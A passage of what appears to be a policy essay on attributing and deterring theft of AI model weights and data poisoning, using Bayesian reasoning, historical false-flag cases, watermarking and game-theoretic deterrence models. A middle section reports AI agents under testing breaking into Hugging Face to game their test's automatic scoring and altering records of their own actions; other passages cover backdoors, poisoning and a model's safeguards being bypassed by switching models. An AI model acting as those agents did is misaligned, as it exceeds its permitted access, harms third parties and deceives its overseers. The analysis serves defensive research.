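Bayes' rule is the standard formula for calculating how much new evidence should change an investigator's beliefs. Suppose that, before looking at the code, an investigator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that suspect A is responsible, a 30 percent chance that B is, and a 10 percent chance that C is. The investigator then finds tool marks in the code, which are distinctive programming habits. These marks appear in 80 percent of A's operations and 10 percent of everyone else's.

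To update, the investigator multiplies each starting belief by the chance of seeing the marks if that suspect were guilty:

- A: 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48
- B: 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03
- C: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

These add up to 0.52. A was already the leading suspect, and the marks raise the probability that A did it to 0.48 divided by 0.52, or about 92 percent.

Now suppose B knows what A's code looks like and plants A's marks in half of its own operations. B's figure rises to 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, the total becomes 0.64, and the investigator's confidence that A did it falls to 75 percent. The code is the same, but the investigator has changed their view of how often B plants A's marks, which examining the code cannot settle.

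More clues of the same kind may not help. Suppose the investigator finds a second mark, which also appears in 80 percent of A's operations and 10 percent of the others', independently of the first. If nobody is faking, confidence that A did it rises to 99 percent. But if B plants both marks in half of its operations, and never plants just one, confidence is about 72 percent, slightly lower than with one mark. This is because A itself leaves both marks only 64 percent of the time, so finding both suggests planting slightly more than finding one does. Evidence that B cannot plant, such as an intercepted conversation among A's officers, is much more useful.

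The calculation also depends on the real culprit being on the list of suspects. If the investigator never considered the culprit, the formula still divides all the belief among A, B and C.

### Two cases that pointed the wrong way

The Pentagon had this problem in February 1998, when intruders entered many of its unclassified computers while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), an advisory the FBI sent to its field offices during the attacks, gives their scale and timing as the reasons for concern. The traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates, among other countries, which seemed consistent with Iraqi involvement. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre recalls in DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* that officials decided after about a week that they were probably dealing with ordinary hackers, but could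 not be sure because part of the trail ran overseas.

Investigators sought nine court orders. While they traced the intruders, they quietly kept them away from new machines and fed them worthless files. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, the trail ended at a house in Cloverdale, California. Agents searched the homes of two 16-year-olds, who confessed and told them about an accomplice in Israel. Records published by the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, describe the pair as working under the direction of an Israeli teenager. The timing had made Iraq look likelier than the technical evidence justified. The intruders had used a known weakness that administrators had been told to fix two months earlier, so almost anyone could have broken in.

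The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea planted false clues to mislead investigators. During the opening ceremony, their malware knocked out the Games' Wi-Fi and website, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Researchers soon found code resembling the work of North Korean hackers, and others found similarities with Chinese groups. The strongest clue was a hidden block of data in which Microsoft's programming tools record how a program was built. It exactly matched the block in a known North Korean file. But researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed that the tools listed in the block could not have produced the rest of the program, which meant that somebody had copied the block from the North Korean file.

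Within weeks, the Washington Post reported that US intelligence officials blamed Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. In 2020 the Justice Department charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks. The forgery failed because the forgers were careless about one detail. A more careful forgery might have lasted longer, at least among people who could not see the intelligence agencies' evidence.

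### What a government knows and what it can show

A government that has read a foreign officer's emails may be 95 percent sure that the officer ordered a theft. If it publishes the emails, the officer's service will find out how they were read and cut off the access. But outsiders who see only the traces left by the thief's tools have no reason to be more than 75 percent sure, the figure used in the false-flag example. The US case against North Korea over the Sony attack at first looked weak in public for the same reason. What a court would accept as proof is a separate question.

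Rid and Buchanan compare two ways of handling this. In a 2012 speech, US Defense Secretary Leon Panetta described a destructive attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later. Newspapers took this as an accusation, but Panetta had offered no evidence connecting Iran to the attack. The 2014 indictment of the Chinese officers gave far more detail about the victims and the stolen files, but it also revealed little about how investigators had identified the culprits. Mandiant, a private security company, had published more forensic evidence on the same military unit 15 months earlier. Companies can publish such evidence more freely because they have no spies to protect.

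Rid and Buchanan want governments to release more detail than they usually do. Details make an accusation more believable, let outside experts test and improve it, and show other potential victims what to look for. They also want accusers to state how confident they are. Their advice is hardest to follow when the case rests on a single human source, because even a small detail might expose that person. An international body could examine such evidence in confidence, if governments trusted it enough to share the evidence.

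### Evidence from a stolen model

A stolen copy of the weights can itself serve as evidence, but its hash will no longer match the original's if the thief has changed anything. Thieves have good reasons to make changes, such as compressing the weights so they are faster to send. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After some retraining, it scored only 1.6 percent lower on a test of general knowledge. At 1.15 bits per weight, a trillion weights would fit into about 144 gigabytes. A thief sending 10 gigabytes a day would need about two weeks, compared with 100 days for the terabyte file in the earlier example. The thief would therefore have much less time to make a mistake.

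A forensic watermark is meant to survive such changes. In one common design, it works like this:

1. The developer chooses a secret key, which defines a number of different sums over the weights, each adding some and subtracting others.
2. During training, the developer nudges the weights slightly so that each sum comes out positive or negative in a chosen pattern. A positive sum stands for 1 and a negative sum for 0.
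3. When a suspicious model turns up, the developer computes the same sums from its weights and compares the pattern.

An unrelated model should match each bit about half the time by chance. With 64 bits, the chance of matching all of them is about 1 in 18 quintillion. Further training may flip a few bits, but even with 8 of the 64 wrong, a match at least that close would arise by chance in only about one in 3.6 billion unrelated models. These odds assume that the bits are independent and that the thief does not know the key. Brown and colleagues compared watermarks with two other defences, making weights harder to compress and changing them regularly, and found watermarks the most promising because they were cheap and reasonably robust.

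A developer could also put a different mark in the copy at each data centre. The mark would show which data centre the copy leaked from, narrowing the suspects to people with access there. But publishing the key to prove the case would help other thieves remove the mark, so the developer may prefer to show this evidence in private too.

A watermark of this kind can be read only from the weights. If the thief only sells access to the model, the developer has to rely on its answers. One option is to train the model beforehand to give odd replies to secret questions, which then serve as a fingerprint. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted such fingerprints in 11 models and found that they could survive fine-tuning. The fingerprint is a harmless backdoor and, like other backdoors, is hard for anyone else to find. However, a thief who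 suspects one can filter out strange questions before they reach the model.

Provenance tests need no preparation, because they look for similarities that any copy inherits. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to see whether one model descended from another. Across more than 600 models, their test found 80 to 90 percent of the related pairs, and 5 to 10 percent of the pairs it flagged were unrelated. That is accurate enough to justify opening an investigation, but not to settle it. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion weights, and their makers had not tried to hide the models' origins.

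Tests on the weights are more reliable. Training begins from random numbers, and traces of those numbers remain in the finished model. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues used these traces to test all 210 pairs among 21 downloadable models. They correctly identified every pair with a shared origin, including pairs in which a model had since been trained on much more text.

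The two kinds of test can also help tell theft from distillation. A model trained on another model's answers may give very similar answers, but its weights will look unrelated because it started from different random numbers. A careful thief can exploit this by using the stolen model in private to train a fresh one, then releasing only the fresh one. Its weights will look unrelated to the stolen model's, and its answers will give no more evidence of theft than ordinary distillation would.

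Even a perfect match proves only that somebody has a copy. The company running it may have bought it from a criminal, who may have bought it from an employee. Investigators would still have to trace the copy back to the theft using logs, servers and intercepts, as in any other case.

### Poisoned data has almost no trail

A developer that finds poisoned text in its public data may have kept the text, the web address and the collection date, but none of these identifies who wrote it. People can post on most sites using an account opened with a false name, and others may have copied the text elsewhere before the developer collected it. By the time anyone finds the backdoor, the website may have deleted its records. The reported poisoning of DeepSeek's R1 has a known culprit only because Pliny the Liberator took credit for it.

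Investigators could check who changed what in the edit histories of code repositories and online encyclopedias, and the company hosting an account may still know which IP address it was opened from. The hidden behaviour might suggest a motive, but an enemy of China might also plant a backdoor that favours China to get it blamed. The best opportunity may come later, when someone tries to use the backdoor. Some backdoors are useful only if someone sends a trigger, and a developer that knows the trigger can watch for accounts that send it. This would not work for a backdoor that ordinary customers set off without knowing, such as one that adds bugs to American software.

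Poisoning the private data used in post-training is easier to trace. Few people have access to that data, and signed records of each version can narrow the change down to a day and a handful of accounts. Investigators then face the ordinary problem of working out whether an employee made the change or someone else used that employee's password.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They came from OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills and had not meant them to attack anyone. The case shows how far a capable victim can get in identifying an AI attacker without its owner's help.

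Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. It was using language models to sort its security alerts, which together revealed the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. It thought the agents' software looked like a tool for security research. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it or which model the agents ran on. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without any. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong. The agents ran on OpenAI models under internal testing, one of which was never meant for release.

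Even OpenAI did not know at first that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI made the connection when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials found in its own investigation.

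OpenAI identified its own models as the culprits a week after the attack ended, using records that Hugging Face could not see. Hugging Face had reconstructed much of what the agents did, but it learned who was responsible only when OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A hostile government would have kept quiet. The police or an intelligence agency might eventually have traced the agents, but nobody had done so in the five days between the two announcements.

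The first public accounts also needed correcting. The two companies initially gave different descriptions of how the agents got in. Hugging Face later revised its account of how long the attack lasted and what data was involved. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company also corrected its statements about third parties. A government that retaliated in the first week would have acted on details that soon changed.

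The motive took longest to establish. OpenAI first said that its models were looking for the answers to a test they were taking. In August, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis of about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, which included their written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. By then the agents could already produce answers. They were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked, so they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned.

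METR and Redwood could read what many of the attacking agents were thinking as they decided to join in, which few investigators of human hackers can ever do. They could do so only because OpenAI gave them the transcripts, and a state that traced an attack to a foreign laboratory could not count on the same cooperation. The agents had also put a lot of work into altering the records of their own actions.

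It would also have to decide how much blame the laboratory deserved. *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’* argues that knowing who launched a cyberattack often leaves the attacker's culpability unclear, because the effects are indirect and an operation can have several purposes. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm. Rivals such as the United States and China would find it much harder to believe that the agents had acted on their own, even if they had.

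### Do AI agents make attribution harder?

Several of the clues that Rid and Buchanan describe come from human habits, such as when people keep office hours, make spelling mistakes in their own language or reuse code that took them weeks to write. An AI agent can work all night, write in any language and produce new code for each target. It may still have habits that identify the model, but thousands of unrelated people may be using that model. In the Bayesian example, if A, B and C all use the same downloadable agent, the traces it leaves are equally likely whoever is guilty, so the probability that A did it stays at 60 percent.

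AI agents may also weaken Lindsay's argument about size. If a few people with enough computing power can run an operation that used to take a large staff, fewer people can make a mistake or talk on the phone.

Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that Chinese models make the problem worse because their developers, unlike American ones, don't report criminal use. Lee describes an attack in early July 2026 in which up to eight agents spent four days inside Taiwanese government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli company that analysed the attack, could not tell which model the agents used. Identifying the model could help investigators, because its provider may hold the customer's payment details and every instruction the customer gave. If the attacker runs a downloaded model on its own machines, however, no provider has those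 records.

But agents still need computers and network connections, which investigators can trace as before. Lee also describes how the US Justice Department seized the web domains behind two hacking tools in August 2026 and tied them to a contractor whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security. The group had been operating since 2018, so the tracing was not quick.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) list 12 traces that an AI agent might leave in *Signals in the Noise*. They were looking for agents that had escaped human control, but some of the traces would also help identify an attacker. They rate traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models as high in value, and habits such as a preference for certain web domains or cloud services as medium. They rate activity at an inhuman pace as low because it is easy to imitate. They based these ratings on a literature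 review and 14 interviews. When they published in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, they had no confirmed incident to test the ratings on. They also expect outsiders to see less as more agents run on private machines.

AI has clearly helped investigators handle large amounts of evidence. The agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, most of which failed, and Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that such attacks increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Hugging Face used its own AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally have taken days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

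All of that help was on the technical layer. Hugging Face learned what the agents had done and which passwords they had touched, but not who was running the agents. AI could also help an intelligence service search its intercepts, though only if the service has intercepted something useful. For now, an attacker who rents a well-monitored commercial model is probably easier to identify than a human hacker, because the provider can look up the account. A state that runs its own copy of a downloadable model on hijacked machines is probably harder to identify.

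## Can a threat deter when the wrong party might be blamed?

A threat of punishment can still deter when the victim might blame the wrong party, but it deters less. Since the chances of detection and attribution multiply, the threat works only if

gain from the attack < chance of detection × chance of correct blame × cost of punishment

This rule assumes that the victim responds once it has named the culprit and that the attacker keeps the gain. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) uses a variant in which retaliation also wipes out the gain. If the gain is B and retaliation inflicts a loss of C, the attacker holds back once the chance of retaliation reaches B/(B + C). When the loss is four times the gain, a 20 percent chance of retaliation is enough, compared with 25 percent when the attacker keeps the gain. Theft fits the first rule, because a victim can rarely be sure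 of recovering every copy of a file. Poisoning is closer to the second, because a developer that finds a backdoor can withdraw or retrain the model.

Both versions leave out what happens to states that don't attack. A state that expects to be blamed anyway has less reason not to attack. Both also assume that the chance of blaming the right party depends only on forensics, but it also depends on who else is attacking.

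### A game with several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models both problems as a game between one defender and several potential attackers. In each round, at most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack. Only that attacker knows how much it would gain, and it decides whether to attack. The defender sees only a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as server addresses and the style of any malicious code. If the signal is "business as usual", the defender does nothing. After any other signal, it can punish one suspect, several or none. The signal may be a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong party.

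An attacker loses 1 when punished, so gains are expressed as multiples of that loss. The defender loses something when attacked and recovers part of it by punishing the right party. This benefit might come from stopping an attack in progress, gaining a reputation for toughness or satisfying angry voters. If the defender punishes an innocent party, it loses 1 minus any benefit from punishing.

Each attacker has a cutoff and attacks only when its gain is higher:

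cutoff = sum over all signals of [P(signal if it attacks) − P(signal if nobody attacks)] × P(defender punishes it after that signal)

The cutoff is how much attacking raises the attacker's own risk of punishment. If a state has a 60 percent chance of punishment when it attacks and a 15 percent chance when nobody does, its cutoff is 0.45. Punishing states after false alarms weakens deterrence because it narrows this gap.

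The defender uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each suspect is to be guilty:

belief that a suspect is guilty = P(suspect attacks) × P(signal if suspect attacks) ÷ P(signal)

Here P(suspect attacks) is the chance that the suspect gets an opportunity to attack and takes it. P(signal) is the chance that the signal arises for any reason, including attacks by others and false alarms.

The defender then punishes a suspect if

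benefit of correct punishment > 1 − belief that the suspect is guilty

A defender with a benefit of 0.3 punishes a suspect only when it is more than 70 percent sure of the suspect's guilt, while one with a benefit of 0.6 needs to be only more than 40 percent sure. The attackers' and defender's choices depend on one another, because attackers respond to the risk of punishment and the defender's suspicions depend on how often each attacker attacks. In equilibrium, each party responds as well as it can to the others.

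### Why one attacker's aggression emboldens the rest

Suppose Russia starts attacking more often. After an ambiguous attack, the defender will suspect Russia more and everyone else less. The others then face a lower risk of punishment, so they take opportunities to attack that they would have passed up before. Baliga says in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) that "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia".

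This game has only one equilibrium. Some theories of crime waves, by contrast, allow two stable outcomes, one fairly peaceful and one with widespread crime, because more crime overstretches the police and so encourages still more. If this game had two equilibria, there would be an attacker whose attack rate rose by the largest proportion from the first to the second. Its share of all attacks would grow, so the defender would suspect it at least as much as before after every signal. It should therefore face at least as much punishment and have no reason to attack more, which contradicts the assumption that its attack rate rose.

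Attack rates also differ less than the attackers' motives would suggest. The most aggressive state is the most suspect, so it waits for larger gains. A less aggressive state can attack for smaller gains because suspicion falls on the more aggressive one. A defender that watches only its worst enemies therefore makes it easier for others to attack.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and do not come from the paper. There are two equal attackers and no false alarms. An attacker loses 1 if punished. Attackers' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1.25, and the defender's benefit from correct punishment is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. In each period there is a 20 percent chance that one of the attackers gets an opportunity to attack. Attacks are therefore rare enough that the defender never punishes anyone without detecting an attack.

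Suppose a defender detects 80 percent of attacks, always identifies the culprit, and punishes every attack it detects. An attacker then acts only when the gain exceeds a cutoff of 0.8. Gains are below 0.8 in 64 percent of opportunities, so the attacker takes the other 36 percent.

If the defender can never tell the two attackers apart, each is 50 percent likely to be guilty. The defender punishes a suspect only when its benefit is above 0.5, which happens 44 percent of the time. The cutoff falls to 0.8 × 0.44, or about 0.36, and each attacker takes 72 percent of its opportunities. If the evidence identifies the culprit in 60 percent of detected cases and gives no information about who did it in the rest, each attacker takes 50 percent of its opportunities.

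The table gives the share of opportunities that each attacker takes.

| Chance of detection | Culprit always identified | Identified in 60% of detected cases | Never identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36% | 50% | 72% |
| 20% | 84% | 88% | 93% |

If one attacker always attacks and the defender can never tell the two attackers apart, the other attacker comes under less suspicion. With 80 percent detection, suspicion of it falls from 50 to 43 percent, and it takes 76 percent of its opportunities to attack instead of 72 percent. So one state's aggression emboldens the other, but only slightly.

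Detection makes a much larger difference. Someone who plants a well-hidden backdoor is probably closer to the bottom row than the top. In the bottom row, perfect identification would reduce attacks only from 93 to 84 percent, because the defender cannot punish attacks it never notices. Raising detection to 80 percent, without any ability to identify the culprit, would reduce them to 72 percent. A government that wants to deter data poisoning should therefore prioritize detecting attacks over identifying who made them. Detection also lets the developer remove the poison, a benefit the example does not count.

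But the example has only two suspects, and the defender is often willing to act on even odds and may punish both for one attack. If its benefit from correct punishment never rose above 0.5, it would never act without identifying the culprit, and detection alone would deter nobody. The same would happen with ten equally likely suspects, since each would have only a 10 percent chance of being guilty. Poisoned text on the public web could easily have that many plausible sources, so detection is likely to deter poisoning only if investigators can also narrow down the suspects.

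### Which improvements in evidence help

Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements in evidence strengthen deterrence and others can weaken it. In the table, "helps" means that no attacker attacks more often than before. The AI examples are illustrations.

| Change in the evidence | Effect on deterrence | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting more of one attacker's attacks, with evidence that never leads the defender to punish anyone else | Helps | An alarm that reliably shows who copied the weights |
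| Fewer false alarms | Helps | Routine backups no longer look like theft |
| Better detection that leaves the culprit just as easy to identify as before | Helps | A scanner that finds more backdoors, whoever planted them |
| Failing to notice attacks that the defender used to detect but not punish the culprit for | Helps | A lab stops noticing pranks that resemble a state's poisoning |
| Detecting more attacks, with evidence that can implicate someone else | Can backfire | A scanner that finds one state's backdoors but makes them look like another's |
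| Refining evidence that was already strong enough for punishment | Can backfire | A new forensic test that clears up only some cases |

The first four changes help because they would raise some attackers' cutoffs and lower nobody's if attack rates stayed the same. Those attackers then attack less, which gives the others less cover, so the others attack less too.

The fourth is odd because it means a defender can benefit from detecting less. The paper's example is Solar Sunrise, the 1998 computer break-ins that looked like Iraq's work but came from teenagers. The United States would deter Iraq better by not detecting the teenagers if the risk of confusing the two makes it reluctant to punish real Iraqi attacks. An AI developer should not copy this, because it also needs to detect poisoned data in order to remove it, whereas detection in the paper's game is useful only for punishing someone.

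Baliga and colleagues show how better detection can backfire with a hypothetical in which Iran defends itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia. At first Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Iran can no longer be confident that Saudi Arabia is behind the attacks that look Saudi, so it stops punishing them, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which weakens the evidence against Israel, so Iran stops punishing Israel too and both countries attack whenever they can.

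### Waiting for certainty

A defender can also weaken deterrence by looking for more proof than it needs. Suppose a government punishes a suspect only when it is at least 70 percent sure of guilt, and a certain kind of evidence makes it 75 percent sure. In 100 such cases, it punishes 75 guilty suspects and 25 innocent ones. A new forensic test then splits these cases into two equal groups, one in which the government is certain of guilt and one in which it is only 50 percent sure. It punishes the 50 suspects in the first group and lets the other 50 go, 25 of whom are guilty. When this evidence turns up, a guilty suspect's chance of being punished has therefore fallen from 100 percent to about 67 percent.

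The test protects the innocent, which may well be worth some loss of deterrence. But attackers who know about it will change their behaviour. In another of the paper's examples, the United States sometimes retaliates when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and North Korea takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack. The United States then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the snippet is missing, analysts have more reason to suspect a false alarm, so the United States retaliates only a third of the time, down from two-thirds before the discovery. North Korea now takes a third of its opportunities.

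Watermarks in model weights could have a similar effect. Finding the mark in a rival's model would be very strong evidence of theft. But if investigators didn't find it, officials might doubt logs and intercepts they would previously have acted on, even though a careful thief may have removed the mark.

Baliga and colleagues conclude that pursuing too much certainty is usually a mistake, but this depends on attackers knowing how good the defender's evidence is. A defender that improves its forensics in secret can only gain, because it punishes more accurately and attackers have no reason to change their behaviour.

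### Deciding in advance

Once an attack has happened, it is too late to deter it, so the defender weighs only the benefit of punishing the right party against the risk of punishing the wrong one. Before the attack, the defender wants attackers to expect a harsher response than this comparison would justify. A government can partly commit itself to that response by publishing a doctrine, issuing standing orders or giving commanders authority in advance.

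In the game, a defender that can commit to a retaliation policy in advance never faces more attacks from any potential attacker, and may face fewer. The best policy is harsher after some signals than it would be without commitment, but it can be milder after others. In one example, a defender that cannot commit retaliates half the time after both moderate and strong evidence, and the attacker always attacks. With commitment, the defender retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence. The attacker then stops attacking when its gain would be smaller. Attacks become rare enough that moderate evidence is more likely to be a false alarm, so the defender has less reason to act on it.

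For AI theft, this supports firmly promising to respond when the evidence is clear and holding back when it is not. Threatening any country whose servers appear in the logs would be poor policy, because anyone can rent or hijack a server there.

Deterrence also depends on which punishments the defender can choose from. In the game, adding a harsher punishment always strengthens deterrence, because the defender uses the new punishment only when it prefers that to the existing options. Adding a milder one can weaken deterrence. For example, a government with only heavy sanctions might impose them when it is 80 percent sure of the culprit. If it could also issue a travel ban, it might choose the ban instead, and attackers would expect less punishment. Baliga and colleagues note that their game leaves out some objections to severe threats, such as the danger of making the first use of nuclear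 weapons seem normal.

### False flags and deterrable adversaries

Other things being equal, an attacker that can imitate others picks states that are more aggressive, easier to imitate, or easier to detect and identify. A state whose attacks usually leave clear traces is a good disguise because a defender that sees those traces will be quick to blame that state. If an American developer expects Chinese espionage, other thieves have a reason to make their work look Chinese, and a thief might even want the two countries to fight.

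AI may make it easier for one attacker to pass as another. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five known state hacking groups in simulated networks. In the ten runs where the agents took over the network, 55 to 80 percent of the techniques they used appeared in the documented profile of the group they were copying. Real groups share many techniques, so this does not show that the imitation would fool an experienced analyst. Still, small groups could now attempt imitations that once took much more skill. Baliga and colleagues let only one attacker in their model imitate others, because the game has several possible equilibria when all attackers can imitate one another.

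Baliga and colleagues recommend that the defender direct extra threats at the most deterrable adversary rather than the most aggressive one. A state is more deterrable if its attacks are easy to attribute or if a little more punishment would change its mind. A very aggressive state might attack despite the extra threats.

The easiest culprit to deter may be an employee thinking of selling a model's weights. Access logs could identify the employee, and a prison sentence would be a severe penalty. A foreign intelligence service is harder to identify and may value the weights far more than it fears sanctions. Deterring employees could also help deter the intelligence service, since there would be fewer other suspects if it attacked. This benefit is less certain if the defender commits to its policy in advance, because attackers' decisions then depend less on one another.

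### Claims that nobody can check

A government might try to deter attacks by boasting about its ability to retaliate, but it cannot easily prove the boast, because showing a cyberweapon may reveal the software flaw it exploits and let others fix it. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, study whether such claims can deter attacks anyway. In their game, a defender is either strong or weak at retaliating and can claim to be either without penalty. A single attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack. The defender then receives imperfect evidence of an attack and decides whether to retaliate.

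Defenders cannot always be honest in equilibrium, because if attackers believed every claim, some defenders would gain by lying, for instance by claiming strength they lacked. Claims can still be informative, though. In an example from an earlier version, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), a strong defender always claims to be strong and a weak one does so 44 percent of the time. The attack rate is 71.5 percent, compared with 77.2 percent in an equilibrium where the attacker ignores the claims.

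This modest benefit comes from admissions of weakness, not claims of strength. The paper's formulas imply that the attacker strikes 87 percent of the time after hearing "strong" and only 41 percent of the time after hearing "weak". In this equilibrium, defenders who claim strength retaliate whatever the evidence shows, so the attacker gains little safety by staying peaceful. Defenders who admit weakness retaliate only when the evidence points to an attack. A threat works better if the other side believes it can avoid punishment by behaving well.

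In a second example, informative claims raise the attack rate from 26 to 73 percent yet leave the defender slightly better off, a result Welburn and colleagues call "anti-deterrence". The defender benefits because more of the attacks come when it is strong, and because there are fewer peaceful periods in which it could retaliate by mistake. But the example assumes that a strong defender recovers 90 percent of its loss by retaliating correctly. A developer whose unreleased model is already running on a foreign server would probably recover much less, so the result gives AI developers little reason to welcome attacks.

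### When a victim keeps quiet

A victim may also choose not to accuse an attacker it has identified. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone blame Israel. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) explains such silence with a "blame game" between an attacker and a victim. Blame hurts an attacker only if the attacker is vulnerable, for example to retaliation by the victim or to a loss of standing if exposed. A victim that accuses an invulnerable attacker looks weak or provokes another attack.

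A knowledgeable victim can tell whether the attacker is vulnerable. One that cannot tell should make an accusation if

chance that the attacker is vulnerable > (C − n) ÷ (g + C)

Here C is the victim's loss from accusing an invulnerable attacker, n is its loss from doing nothing, and g is its gain from accusing a vulnerable one. With invented values of 6 for C, 1 for n and 4 for g, the victim needs to be more than 50 percent sure that the attacker is vulnerable before making an accusation. If public anger raises n to 4, the threshold falls to 20 percent. A government under pressure may therefore accuse someone on much weaker evidence.

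An invulnerable attacker always attacks in this game, however good the victim's forensics are. Edwards and colleagues find that victims rarely benefit from improving their own attribution and do better by reducing the attacker's gain or increasing the harm that blame causes. Baliga and colleagues reach a less gloomy result because their game assumes that punishment always hurts. Which assumption fits better depends on the suspect. A country without advanced models of its own would lose little if the victim stole its models in return, but it might still lose a lot from trade sanctions.

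In the blame game, an accident or a third party can end a peace between two states. If the victim wrongly accuses a peaceful rival and retaliates, the rival then has its own reasons to respond. An AI agent acting without orders, like those that broke into Hugging Face, could start such a conflict. Edwards and colleagues argue that conflict is more likely when only one side is good at attribution, because the other may expect to become a victim and strike first.

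### How well the theory fits AI tampering

All these games make simplifications, some of which matter a great deal for AI. One concerns gains for which an attacker needs to succeed only once. In the worked example, a fifth of opportunities are worth more than the entire punishment, so attackers would take those even if every attack were detected and its culprit identified. A copy of a model that lets a state catch up in a military race could be that valuable. If a single theft is enough, a lower attack rate also adds less safety than it seems to. Halving the rate from 72 to 36 percent of opportunities reduces the chance of at least one attack in ten periods only from 79 to 53 percent.

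The games also assume that the victim is the one who punishes. With AI, a private company usually suffers the loss and holds the logs, while a government decides whether to retaliate. The Stimson Center (2025), a US research institute, notes that companies can help with technical attribution but only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. A company may hide a theft to avoid alarming customers and investors. Suppose the developer in the worked example notices 80 percent of attacks, always identifies the culprit, and reports only half of what it finds. The government then learns of 40 percent of attacks, and attackers take 68 percent of their opportunities, compared with 36 percent if the developer reported everything it found.

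The government may also care less than the company does. Edwards and colleagues note that the United States has historically been reluctant to take responsibility for protecting commercial networks, which made the Sony attack harder to respond to. In Baliga and colleagues' terms, such a government benefits less from punishing the right culprit, so it needs stronger evidence before it acts.

Late discovery also weakens deterrence. In the games, the defender receives its evidence soon after the attack, but a backdoor may stay hidden for years. The attacker benefits in the meantime, and the officials who ordered the attack may have left office before anyone finds out. In the best case of the worked example, if attackers treat a penalty three years away as 70 percent as bad as an immediate one, they would take 55 percent of their opportunities instead of 36 percent.

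Hidden sabotage can also change the victim's plans. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) models an unobserved, Stuxnet-inspired attack that distorts a state's view of its chances of success. An AI developer might similarly abandon a promising training method because sabotage had made it look bad, and punishing the saboteur years later would not restore the lost time.

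Finally, the games end after the defender retaliates, but real opponents can hit back. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, an essay for policymakers, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky imagine that Iran steals American fighter-jet plans through a server in China. The United States blames China and disables Chinese military networks for a week. China assumes the accusation is a pretext and attacks the power grid around Washington, and the United States responds with a missile strike.

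Fear of counter-retaliation can weaken a threat even when the defender knows who is guilty. Suppose each retaliation in the worked example provokes a response that lowers the defender's payoff by another 0.3. With 80 percent detection and perfect identification, the defender now punishes only two-thirds of the attacks it detects, and attackers take 57 percent of their opportunities instead of 36 percent. If the defender can never identify the culprit, they take 93 percent instead of 72 percent. Counter-retaliation could instead strengthen the threat if attackers feared escalation even more than the defender did, because being punished would then be worse for them too.

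## What could a state threaten when guilt is probable but not proven?

A state that is fairly sure who stole or altered a model can lawfully threaten measures such as visa bans, export controls and financial sanctions. These don't depend on proof of guilt, because a state may refuse to trade with another or admit its citizens unless it has promised otherwise in a treaty. Proof matters for measures that would otherwise be illegal, such as disabling another country's computers, because a state that retaliates this way against an innocent country has itself broken the law.

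### When an act counts as a state's own

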